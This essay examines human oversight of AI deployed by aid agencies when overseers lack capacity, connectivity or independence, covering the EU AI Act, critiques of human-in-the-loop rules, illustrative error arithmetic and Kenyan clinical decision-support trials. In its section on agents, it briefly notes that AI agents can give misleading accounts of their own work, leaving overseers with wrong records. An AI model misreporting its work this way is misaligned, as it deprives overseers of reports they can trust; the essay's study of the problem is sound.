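# Human oversight of deployed AI when the overseeing institutions are weak or under stress

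## What human oversight means, and who does it in a humanitarian crisis

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means people monitoring a system and intervening to prevent or limit harm. Laws and safety plans rely on it as a safeguard. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires people to oversee high-risk systems because technical measures leave some risk. Such rules assume that somebody can notice an error, stop the system and report to someone independent. That assumption is reasonable for a well-staffed hospital in a stable country, but much less so in a war, a flood or a mass displacement, where the people in charge may have too few staff, no internet connection, or a government watching them closely.

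Aid agencies use AI even in these conditions. Spencer (2021), in *Humanitarian AI*, judged that machines made few if any of the sector's decisions. By 2026, McElhinney, Mazumder and Tjalve wrote in *The governance gap in humanitarian AI* that AI determines who receives aid. British officials were more careful in their foreword to *SAFE AI* (2026), a governance framework for aid agencies by McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues. They wrote that AI is "already influencing" targeting, eligibility decisions and fraud detection. "Influencing" is the safer word because a model can shape every decision even when a person signs off on each one.

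### Oversight and the human in the loop

After a seminar in 2025, researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law developed a fuller definition. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a deliberate activity for which an organisation has to assign and train people, often in several roles. The researchers measure its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe, so the presence of a reviewer is not enough to show that oversight works.

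The narrower term "human in the loop" means that a person reviews or approves a system's output before it takes effect. Developers often use the phrase as a general reassurance. *Humanwashing* (2026) traces part of this habit to European data protection law, whose rules on automated decisions exempt systems in which a human plays a role. The exemption gave organisations a reason to claim a human in the loop without saying what that human does.

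Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a cleaner test by asking what happens if the person does nothing. Suppose a model draws up a list of families for a cash payment. If the money moves only after a programme officer approves the list, the officer is a "gate" and is "in the loop". If the money moves on Friday unless the officer objects, the officer is a "switch" and is "on the loop". The difference matters where staff fall ill, flee or lose their phone signal, because losing a gate stops the payment and leaves hungry families waiting, while losing a switch lets the payment go out with any errors uncorrected. Baum and Laux also stress that a person in either position needs the skill, information and authority to use it.

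In a more distant arrangement, people set a system's objectives and review its overall performance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this "over the loop" and notes that reviewers discover harm to individuals late. It recommends matching the arrangement to the stakes, with a person approving each decision above a certain value or wherever the population is vulnerable. Nearly everyone in a humanitarian crisis is vulnerable, so taken literally, this advice would require a reviewer for almost every decision in the places with the fewest reviewers. As the volume of cases rises, reviewers also tend to approve decisions without properly checking them.

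### Three layers

Human oversight involves more than watching single decisions. Gaube and colleagues distinguish at least three layers of oversight. One common aid tool, a model that marks damaged buildings by comparing satellite images from before and after a disaster, can illustrate all of them. *What deploying AI in humanitarian response teaches us in practice* (Utkar, 2026) describes such models from the perspective of Omdena, a company that builds them.

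Real-time oversight means correcting or halting individual outputs before they cause harm. The damage model can mark a shadow or a pile of debris as a collapsed house, so a local expert checks the map and removes the false marks before the agency sends its assessment teams.

Systemic oversight means repairing the system, or the way people use it. Training images often come from a narrow set of places, as Utkar reports, so the model is less reliable where people build differently. Someone who compares maps with field visits over several weeks could notice the pattern and have the developer retrain the model on local buildings.

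Compliance oversight means enforcing laws, contracts and an agency's own rules. For example, if the supplier updates the damage model without telling anyone, a compliance officer could forbid staff to use the maps until somebody has done the fresh risk assessment that *SAFE AI* calls for after every such update.

These layers depend on each other. A reviewer can correct the same mistake in two hundred entries, but the model will keep making it unless someone reports it to a person who can change the model.

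### The overseers in an aid operation

Field staff are closest to a model's errors because they register families and hand out food, and can compare its output with the person in front of them. They can usually stop an error only in a single case, and only if the agency lets them override the system. Spencer warned that staff who must decide quickly in a changing crisis could increasingly defer to a model without questioning it.

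Headquarters sees totals, dashboards and the complaints that reach it. Unlike field staff, it can normally suspend a system across a whole country, but it works at a distance. *The use of third-party monitoring in insecure contexts* (Sagmeister, Steets and colleagues, 2016) covers aid to Afghanistan, Somalia and Syria. At the time of the study, the great majority of international aid personnel in Afghanistan worked from Kabul, and most international organisations in south and central Somalia ran their programmes from Nairobi or Mogadishu through local partners.

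Donors, mainly governments, see the reports that agencies send them. They can withhold the next payment, which is a strong power but works slowly. *Accountability and Learning*, by the research group Humanitarian Outcomes, found that aid monitoring systems put accountability to donors ahead of accountability to the people receiving aid.

Auditors examine records, usually after the event. They can expose a failure and press for changes, but rarely have the power to halt a programme. *SAFE AI* tells agencies to include a right to audit in their contracts with AI suppliers. Its May 2026 edition also envisaged an independent audit function, which did not yet exist.

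Agencies and donors may hire a third-party monitor, an outside firm or group, to check aid in places their own staff cannot go. *Data sharing and third-party monitoring in humanitarian response* (Diepeveen, Bryant and colleagues, 2022) notes that these monitors are often private companies working for donors. Monitors are best at checking simple facts, such as how much food arrived, how many people received it, and whether a well exists. They cannot stop anything on their own authority, and their clients do not fully trust them. Sagmeister and colleagues found that agencies in Afghanistan mostly rated the credibility of monitors' data between 5 and 7 out of 10, and that almost all of these agencies had encountered irregularities, such as data from places the monitors had never visited. The World Food Programme, the UN's food agency, therefore ran random spot checks on its own monitors.

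Spencer points out that UN agencies must often share data with host governments as a condition of working in the country, so these governments can see a great deal. They can also stop almost any aid work. *OCHA Says 18 Humanitarian Aid Programmes Suspended in Afghanistan in July* (Rahmati, 2026) reports the UN humanitarian office's count of programmes that Taliban restrictions suspended that month. A government with that power could halt a harmful AI system or stop people from checking one.

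Vendors, the companies that supply the software, may be the only ones able to inspect a model's inner workings or its full logs. They can also alter or withdraw the model, sometimes without the agency's consent. McElhinney and colleagues warn that reliance on vendors can shift control away from humanitarian organisations, and they advise agencies to keep the power to pause, modify or shut down a system.

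People receiving aid are often the first to know that something has gone wrong, because they go home without food, but they have the least power to act on it. *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence* describes technical outputs that carry authority although affected people cannot inspect or contest them. In *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model*, Vinck and Pham (2026), who co-founded the survey tool KoboToolbox, ask who can say no to AI deployed in the name of people in crisis. People can report problems through a complaint line or a feedback desk, but someone else decides whether to stop the system.

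### Capacity, connectivity and independence

An overseer can fail if it lacks any one of three things. One is capacity, which means the staff, skill, time and authority needed to do the job. An office that has lost capacity may still look normal from outside, even though the reviewer approves every case because four hundred more are waiting, or the only analyst who understood the model has left. The Berlin institute GPPi surveyed aid workers about what hinders good monitoring, and its *Monitoring aid in insecure environments* (2016) puts capacity constraints first.

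Connectivity is a working link through which overseers can see what a system does and send it corrections. They can lose it suddenly. In autumn 2025, mobile phone and internet services went down across Afghanistan after the Taliban ordered a cut, which also disrupted flights and financial services, according to the Reuters story in RAWA News' *Afghanistan’s cellphone, internet services down after Taliban ordered cut* (2025). During such a cut, a headquarters abroad can oversee very little, but software that runs offline on a clinic's tablet keeps running with any faults it already had.

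Independence means that an overseer is free from the people, company or government whose conduct it checks. It can erode without anyone giving an order. Sagmeister and colleagues describe an aid organisation in Syria whose monitors became biased as they grew closer to the bakery owners who received its flour. They also found signs that monitors with deep local roots, who have the best access, are less likely to report corruption, because a critical report may end that access or put them in danger.

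Some institutions are always weak, while others are adequate until a sudden stress. A small aid group with no data specialist and a poor connection is always weak, but its managers know or can learn its limits, and can choose a simpler system or none. Sudden stress is harder to plan for, because it removes a check that worked when the agency tested it. The cause may be a shutdown, an offensive, a government order or a loss of funding. *UN Says More Than 100 Health Centers Shut in Afghanistan* (Rahmati, 2026) attributes the closures to cuts in humanitarian funding. The event that weakens the overseers can also damage the system. McElhinney and colleagues give the example of a mass displacement that silently invalidates a model's training data, so that its errors multiply just when staff have the least time to look for them.

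### The technologies and how they fail people

In biometric registration, an agency records fingerprints, irises or faces and matches them later, usually to confirm that the right person collects the aid. To select recipients, a model scores households or areas using data such as surveys, phone records or satellite images, and the agency directs aid according to the scores. A trigger is a preset threshold in a model's output that releases money or starts an action, such as paying farmers when a drought index passes the threshold. Mobile money is an account on a phone that lets an agency pay people who have no bank account. It needs a network and, in most places, a local agent with cash on hand. Language-model assistants write answers to questions, and a clinic worker might use one to check a treatment plan or an analyst to summarise reports. Some newer ones are agents, which carry out many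 steps of a task by themselves.

All of these can produce an exclusion error, the denial of aid to someone who is entitled to it. Overseers easily miss such errors because the programme's records contain little about the excluded person. They can miss whole districts in a similar way. Utkar reports that risk indicators sometimes came out too low in the areas with the weakest data, which in several cases were also the most vulnerable.

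Overseers' willingness to stop a faulty system depends heavily on whether they have a fallback, which is another way to deliver the service when the system fails or is switched off. In food aid, a fallback could be a paper list of recipients and a stock of food. Without one, an overseer must choose between a system that wrongly turns away some families and a shutdown that feeds nobody, and will often leave the system running.

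### What older technology can show about AI

Failures of mobile money and of triggers are evidence about oversight of AI, even though mobile money is not AI and a trigger may be only a threshold on a rainfall figure. In each case the overseer has much the same job of noticing that something is wrong, working out what it means, and getting someone to act. If a manager did not act on a warning about a payment list because they had an interest in the list, replacing it with a neural network would not have helped. Older systems have also been in use long enough for organisations or outsiders to have published post-mortems, which are accounts of how a failure happened.

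Research on human error supports the comparison. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified an irony of automation, which is that the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose the skill and awareness they need when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) starts from this irony and points to early signs of the same decline among people who use AI agents. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, appears with both old and new decision aids.

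An institution that could not catch the errors of a fixed, simple system will probably not catch those of a more complicated one, unless the new system keeps much better records. Success with the simple system is much weaker evidence that an institution can oversee the complicated one. A drought threshold is fixed and yields one number, which an official can compare with the state of the fields. A language model writes fluent prose on any subject, and Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took fluency, or the mere presence of citations, for a sign of accuracy. Some AI systems also change in use, as developers update them or as conditions drift away from the training data.

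The comparison is weakest for agents, because they take actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that a person cannot approve each action of an agent across a long task. Many products still ask for approval along the way, which leads to what Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue", where users keep clicking yes but stop reading. Agents can also give misleading accounts of their own work, so the record an overseer reads may be wrong. Post-mortems of payment lists and rainfall indices offer little guidance on that problem.

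## What oversight theory assumes about capacity, connectivity and independence

Theories of human oversight usually start with one person overseeing one system and describe what that person needs to prevent harm. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), which several recent papers build on, takes the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. It argues that an overseer can do this only with causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

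### The conditions for an effective overseer

Causal power means that the overseer can change what the system does, or at least what follows from its output. A factory robot may need a stop button. For a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the ranking and report the problem to the supplier. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", which only seem to make a difference. A stop button that doesn't work is one example, and an error report that a programme officer sends to an inbox nobody reads would be another.

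Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognize an imminent risk and identify which action would reduce it. This knowledge can be incomplete, and it may be social or cultural as well as technical. For example, an officer who does not know that families in a district share phones could mistake a repeated number on a payment list for fraud.

Self-control is the overseer's ability to choose an action and carry it through. Overseers can lose it when they are exhausted or when the job is monotonous. An ordinary person's mind will wander if they watch over a fleet of self-driving vehicles and almost nothing happens.

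An overseer has fitting intentions when they want to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other people's interests. Low motivation, malice or a conflict of interest can undermine these intentions. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who must keep a hiring tool fair but also invite only the best candidates. The two duties conflict if fairness requires inviting people who look weaker on paper. An aid manager who must report errors in a payment list and also show the donor that payments went out on time faces a similar conflict.

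All four conditions are necessary, but each is a matter of degree. How much of each is enough depends on the setting, and Sterz and colleagues do not set a threshold. An agency can therefore use their account to explain why a reviewer is failing, but not to decide whether a half-trained, tired reviewer is good enough for a food programme.

They also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. It follows that someone who lacked any of the three does not deserve the blame for missing an error. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment involving a drone crash, fits this view. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than those who had one. These are self-reports, so they do not show that a meaningful choice prevents crashes.

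Connectivity hardly appears in this account. Sterz and colleagues list sixteen factors that help or hinder an overseer, including training, time pressure and stop buttons, but a working link to the system is not among them. They do not claim the list is complete, and the omission is harmless in an office or a factory. But if a skilled and well-meaning overseer in Nairobi loses contact with a system in Somalia, they lose both causal power over it and epistemic access to it.

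Gaube and colleagues address this problem more directly. They point out that monitoring is less effective when signs of trouble are hidden, delayed or scattered across several systems. For intervention, they separate the overseer's capability from the feasibility of the action. Capability covers authority, skill, willingness, awareness of the situation and coordination with other overseers. Feasibility covers how often the overseer would have to step in, how much effort and money it would take, how urgent it is, what harm a mistaken intervention could do, and what the rules allow. It also covers damage to the organisation's reputation, which may be too great for an employer to let an otherwise capable overseer act.

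Both accounts concern the overseer. In *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence*, Vinck and Pham also consider the people the system affects. They argue that human review is a genuine safeguard only if reviewers have authority to intervene, understand the system's limits and context, and can see records of its inputs and outputs, and if affected people have an accessible way to appeal. An appeal can reveal an error that no reviewer noticed.

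Vinck and Pham conclude that an agency that cannot provide effective safeguards should in most cases not use the system, and that no system should determine access to aid unless people can appeal and staff have clear authority to reverse its decisions. In their short commentary, they argue from principle and past cases and do not test how often appeals succeed. They also do not specify who should hear appeals, though an appeal to the same officer who approved the list would offer little protection.

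These requirements depend on capacity, connectivity and independence in different mixtures:

| Requirement | Source | Depends mainly on |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Sterz and colleagues | Capacity (authority) and connectivity |
| Epistemic access | Sterz and colleagues | Capacity (skill and time) and connectivity |
| Self-control | Sterz and colleagues | Capacity; also independence, if someone threatens the overseer |
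| Fitting intentions | Sterz and colleagues | Independence |
| Capability to intervene | Gaube and colleagues | Capacity; connectivity for awareness and coordination; independence for willingness |
| Feasibility of intervening | Gaube and colleagues | Capacity for effort and frequency; independence where stopping is costly to the employer |
| Authority and understanding | Vinck and Pham | Capacity |
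| Access to records | Vinck and Pham | Connectivity; also independence, if a vendor or government holds the records |
| Appeal | Vinck and Pham | Connectivity and independence |

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act turns some of these conditions into duties and divides them between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

Article 14 is mostly about design. The European Commission's online text of *Article 14* requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets overseers understand their capacities and limitations and monitor them for anomalies. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

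Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer has reason to think a system presents a risk, it must also suspend use and inform the provider and the national market surveillance authority.

The two articles cover capacity at length but independence much less. Sterz and colleagues found little in the Act that directly matches their condition of fitting intentions, since the law regulates what people do and not why they do it, although its heavy penalties give organisations a reason to behave well. They also noted that Article 14 mentions understanding a system's output but not its input. In aid work the input may be the main problem, because a list of recipients can look sensible to a reviewer who does not know that the survey behind it left out a valley.

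Neither article yet applies to high-risk systems. The rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. For stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, the new date is 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI embedded in products, the law firm Pinsent Masons gives 2 August 2028.

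According to the preamble to the amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the delay was due to late technical standards and the late establishment of governance and conformity assessment frameworks in the member states. Even a rich and peaceful group of countries did not get its overseeing institutions ready on its own timetable. The amendment also relaxed the duty on organisations to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. They now have to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, because lawmakers concluded that the stricter duty was too heavy a burden, especially for smaller companies.

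Xie and Cullen (2025), in *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, argue that current rules assume people can already oversee AI and provide no way to develop that ability. They want to teach it at every level, from school to professional training. This is a plausible answer for a hospital system with decades to plan, but it would do little for an aid office that hires forty people in a week. Xie and Cullen have not yet tested their approach.

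### Can oversight rules make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that an oversight rule can be harmful if people cannot follow it. Green surveyed 41 official documents, including laws, proposals and guidance. Some restricted decisions made solely by a machine, others stressed officials' discretion, and the most demanding called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green then compared these policies with research on how people use algorithms, including evidence that automation bias persists even after people are trained, and concluded that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect.

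The harm comes from the reassurance, because officials who believe that a reviewer will catch the errors may adopt a system they would never trust by itself. Green's clearest example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided that they kept their own discretion. The court upheld the defendant's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is circular, since there is no reason to use a score that must not change any sentence, and a score that may change sentences still raises the worries about errors and bias that led the court to insist on human discretion. The same problem arises when an aid agency describes its targeting model as mere "support" for staff.

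Oversight rules can also shift blame from the people who put a system into use to the people who operate it. In Detroit, police wrongfully arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The vendors and the police chief blamed sloppy work by the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more thorough, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to put such a system into use.

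*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Maintenance workers accidentally cut off water to part of the cooling system, and the reactor shut down automatically, as designed. Then a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Some of the backup pipes were useless because someone had left a valve closed after a routine test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed its position. The operators had no direct reading of the water level. They inferred from another tank that there was too much water and switched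 off the backup pumps.

Newspapers reported the accident as human error. The presidential commission found systemic problems, but also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without "human failures". Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes. But the information they got in the control room was wrong, managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe, and workers had been told to test the valves in a way that cut corners. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the operators had plenty of causal power but very poor epistemic access.

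Misplaced blame can also weaken later oversight. Sterz and colleagues suggest that requiring reviewers to file a report after every override, which makes them answerable for their decisions, may lead them to accept doubtful outputs when they think they could not justify rejecting them.

Sterz and colleagues still warn against giving up on human oversight altogether, and they cite some evidence that better design can help. In several studies, operators did catch the machine's errors. Trainees who are shown deliberate errors can become better at spotting real ones, and people who form their own view of a case before they see the machine's answer are less likely to be swayed by it. In another design, the machine produces a short list of answers that very probably contains the right one. If the list has only one answer, that answer is used, and otherwise a person chooses. On certain tasks, this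 made the joint decisions more accurate.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) looked at how to improve oversight by improving the overseer's job. They had small groups of psychologists and computer scientists check an AI system that graded student tests, then design a better interface on paper. Participants wanted to have a clear role, understand how the AI reached its grades, make a meaningful contribution, and have contact with colleagues. The workshops showed what experts find frustrating but did not test whether the new designs would help them catch more errors.

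Green agrees that better training and design could bring some improvement, but doubts they can fix the problem, for two reasons. Agencies often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge its predictions, which is harder than making their own. Even a perfect reviewer would only correct a system's mistakes, which doesn't help if the system's purpose is unjust.

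Green therefore wants agencies to justify a system before they use it. An agency would have to show in writing that an algorithm suits the decision and provide experimental evidence that people can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. One model is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

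The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Green uses "human oversight" only for a person's judgement at the moment of a particular decision. Faas and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include oversight at the design stage and at the level of an institution, so reviewing a whole system before launch also counts. For a weak institution, the most useful part of Green's proposal is its timing. An agency can test a model at headquarters in a quiet month, while it still has the staff and connection it may lose once an emergency begins. The democratic part of the proposal is harder to apply to an aid agency, because refugees do not elect the agency that feeds them, and the host government may be one of the parties that an overseer needs to be independent of. Repairs to human oversight are also hard to apply, since they require training, extra reviewers and time to think, which an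 overstretched office lacks.

### The assumptions behind safety plans

Plans for safe AI commonly assume that someone will notice a failure, can stop the system, has a fallback, and can report to an independent body. They also assume that other checks exist and will not fail at the same time. Each of these assumptions has a counterpart in the AI Act.

Article 14 requires that overseers can detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". This works best when a failure leaves a visible trace, but an exclusion error in an aid programme may produce no anomaly for overseers to see. Gaube and colleagues add that people are bad at watching passively for long periods.

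The article provides for a stop button. The button helps only if the person who sees the problem is allowed to press it and the command reaches the software, which it will not if the software is running offline.

The Act deals with fallbacks only indirectly, by requiring that overseers can decide not to use the system and that the stop procedure leaves it in "a safe state". Stopping is usually safe for a factory robot, but stopping a payment system leaves people unpaid, so its safe state has to include another way of paying them. Faas and colleagues describe humans as the fallback when AI fails, but an agency that dismissed its registration clerks after buying the software no longer has that option.

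Article 26 of the Act includes a duty to report to an independent body, the market surveillance authority. This duty assumes that the authority has the staff to read the report and the freedom to act on it. The Act's high-risk rules were postponed partly because national frameworks were late, and the audit function envisaged in *SAFE AI* was still only a plan in May 2026.

The Act treats human oversight as one layer among several. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), neighbouring articles cover risk management, data governance, documentation, record keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity, and human overseers deal with the risks that remain. Layers protect well if they have different weaknesses, but they may share some. For example, if a supplier misdescribes the data behind its model, the same false document can mislead the reviewer,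 the compliance officer and the auditor.

When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, the Act bars anyone from acting on a match until two people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police, migration and border authorities. Separate confirmation matters because two people who share responsibility may each leave the checking to the other. Gaube and colleagues found a risk of diffused responsibility when they applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers.

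Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event or pressure disables several checks at once. Three Mile Island had at least two of every safety system, but one misleading reading led the operators to switch off pumps that had started automatically. The pressure can also be deliberate, as when thieves of aid in eastern Congo recruited people at every layer of checks.

### Three illustrative calculations

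Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on these assumptions. All the numbers below are invented for illustration.

**Five checks.** Suppose that five people or offices check an aid programme's payment list: a field officer, a supervisor, a complaint desk, an outside monitor and an auditor. Each misses 20% of the wrong entries. If their misses are independent, the chance that an error gets past all five is

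0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032, or 0.032%.

That is about one error in 3,000. Now add a 10% chance that something compromises all five together, such as a powerful local official who profits from the list, and suppose that they then catch nothing. The chance that an error survives becomes

(0.1 × 1) + (0.9 × 0.00032) ≈ 0.1003, or about 10%.

The risk is now more than 300 times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the shared pressure. A sixth check exposed to the same pressure would reduce the risk only from 10.03% to 10.01%. But if the official could not influence one of the five checks, and that check still missed 20% of errors, the risk would fall to about 2%. An agency with money for one more safeguard should therefore spend it on a check that answers to someone else, even if that check is no more accurate than the others.

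The average hides how unevenly the damage would be distributed. Nine programmes out of ten would catch almost everything, and the tenth would catch nothing. An agency that tested each check in an ordinary month would find the same reassuring 20% every time. The model also treats each check as either sound or completely compromised, whereas real pressure often weakens several checks a little. It also assumes that checks do not affect each other, although a field officer who expects an auditor to look later may take less care.

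A reviewer who needs 3 minutes to check a case properly can check 20 cases an hour. If the system sends 40 an hour, 160 cases are still waiting after an eight-hour day. If payments need the reviewer's approval, 160 families wait for their money. If payments go out unless the reviewer objects, those 160 go out unchecked. The reviewer could instead sign off all 320 cases by spending 90 seconds on each, but then none would be checked properly.

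A more skilled reviewer would not solve this problem. If 5% of the decisions are wrong, the day's 320 cases contain 16 errors. A reviewer who has time to check only half the cases properly will find about 8 of them, even if they catch every error in the cases they check. Adding a second reviewer would provide just enough time for the workload, with none to spare for lunch, illness or hard cases.

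Participants in workshops run by Faas and colleagues were similarly short of time, with 20 minutes to check 82 graded answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses. Selecting cases for review can make such a workload manageable, but the selection rule then needs oversight too. If it sends reviewers only low-confidence decisions, nobody will check the mistakes the model makes with high confidence.

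The calculation leaves out that cases differ in difficulty and arrive in bunches, and that reviewers facing a queue get tired, hurry and start to trust the system more. Real performance could therefore be worse than calculated. It could also be better, if an experienced reviewer recognises that thirty cases share one fault and sends them all back together.

**A slow stop.** A system makes 200 wrong decisions a day. Its data take 5 days to reach headquarters, and staff there need 2 days to review them and order a stop. By then it has made

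200 × (5 + 2) = 1,400 wrong decisions.

Faster review would prevent fewer errors than a better connection. If headquarters cut its review from two days to one, there would still be 1,200 errors, but with an immediate connection and the original two-day review there would be only 400. A field officer with authority to stop the system on the first day could hold the number to about 200, even without a connection. The lack of a fallback could cause more errors than either delay. If managers kept the system running for another 10 days while they prepared a paper list, the total would reach 3,400.

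Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the first batch of data reveals the fault, that the reviewers recognise it, and that the stop order takes effect at once. It also counts every error equally, though a wrongly refused food ration does more harm to a family with no savings than to one with relatives nearby. It leaves out the harm that stopping does to the people the system was serving correctly. After the stop, someone still has to find the 1,400 people and put things right, which may be hardest if the error left them off the list.

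## Trials that measured human checking in clinics and welfare offices

The calculations above used invented numbers, but trials in Kenyan clinics, among doctors in Pakistan and in the welfare programmes of two Indian states provide some real ones. In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random which people or districts get a new system. If the groups are large enough, a later difference between them probably comes from the system.

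### A model that checks clinicians

Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in Nairobi, where patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. In 2025 it tested AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o language model and described in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). When a clinician finishes entering an important part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines, the software sends the record to the model, which returns a colour. Green means no concern. Yellow shows a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician can leave the decision unchanged.

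In this study the machine checks the clinician, the reverse of the usual arrangement, and the clinician then has to judge whether its warning is right. The study therefore measures how clinicians respond to warnings, and gives little evidence on whether they would notice bad advice.

Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Some left before the trial started, leaving 57 with the tool and 49 without it. The model ran silently for the second group and stored its warnings, so the researchers could see what those clinicians would have been told. The paper reports 39,849 visits between late January and mid-April, but its figures for the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians who knew nothing about the tool graded the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

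From March, when the main study period began, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented a diagnostic error in about one in 18 visits and a treatment error in about one in 14. These figures imply that treatment errors fell from roughly 57% of visits to 49%, so clinicians with the tool still made many by the panel's standard.

The improvement came with longer visits, which lasted a median of 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. At that pace, a clinician who worked eight hours without a break would see about 29 patients instead of 37, a reduction that a clinic with a long queue might not accept.

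A green signal also did not reliably mean that the treatment was free of errors. Penda had added a green tick because clinicians kept waiting to see whether a warning would appear. The panel found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the model's final rating of the treatment was green, compared with 68% where it was red. Some of these may not have been real errors, because two physicians who graded the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained one.

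OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the panel, but the panel did not know which clinicians had the tool, so it could not easily favour them. A more serious limitation is that the physicians on the panel graded notes without seeing patients. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so part of the improvement may be better record-keeping. When Korom and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the notes instead, the reduction in treatment errors rose to 22%. They suggest that clinicians may have learned from the tool to write notes that a language model would score highly.

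### Coaching and unanswered warnings

At first, clinicians often left the warnings unresolved. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with the model still marking some part of the record red. It began at 35–40% in both groups, so clinicians who could see the warnings behaved much like those who could not.

Penda then began coaching. Respected colleagues in each clinic explained the tool and gave weekly feedback, and managers showed clinicians how their share of unresolved warnings compared with their peers'. Coaches also asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit, because some had been writing them after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. The share of visits left in red fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which could easily have been chance, and grew to 13%.

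Coaching may not explain all of the improvement, since Penda did not assign it at random. During the first month, its engineers also sped up the tool and rewrote instructions that had caused needless alerts. The rate in the comparison group held steady, so a general improvement across the clinics is unlikely, but this does not show how much of the change came from coaching and how much from the engineers' fixes. Despite the coaching, the rate worsened again towards the end among the tenth of clinicians with the most unresolved warnings, and Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians had disengaged.

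Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, two of them about deaths. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician who did not have the tool. The model had produced several red alerts about this patient, but the study design hid them from the clinician. In the group with the tool, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the model had recommended rechecking the child's breathing and giving oxygen. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw those alerts, because in the early weeks the software did not display red alerts reliably or record whether anyone had acknowledged them.

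Korom and colleagues judged that correct use of the tool might have prevented both deaths. It is not clear in either case that a clinician read a warning and dismissed it. In the infant's case, the missing record makes it impossible to tell whether the clinician was careless or the screen was faulty.

Three other reports involved problems the model had missed, including a drug unsafe in early pregnancy. The reviewers found no case in which the model's advice had created a new danger. That is encouraging, but safety reports cover only the harms that somebody noticed and recorded.

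### Better care on paper, similar outcomes for patients

A second trial, designed mainly to test whether patients did better with the tool, began four days after the first study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in June 2026 in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomised 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics, 52 with the tool and 51 without, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants who did not know which group a patient was in followed up by phone 3 and 14 days after the visit. Six Kenyan family physicians then decided whether the treatment had failed, for example because the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or had a missed diagnosis.

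Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool, and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the result is consistent with the tool making no difference.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), an NPR story from July, reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures but did not mention that the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. The adjusted result may show a decrease and the raw result an increase because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the busiest clinic, clinicians with the tool saw 1,088 of the trial's patients and those without it saw 401.

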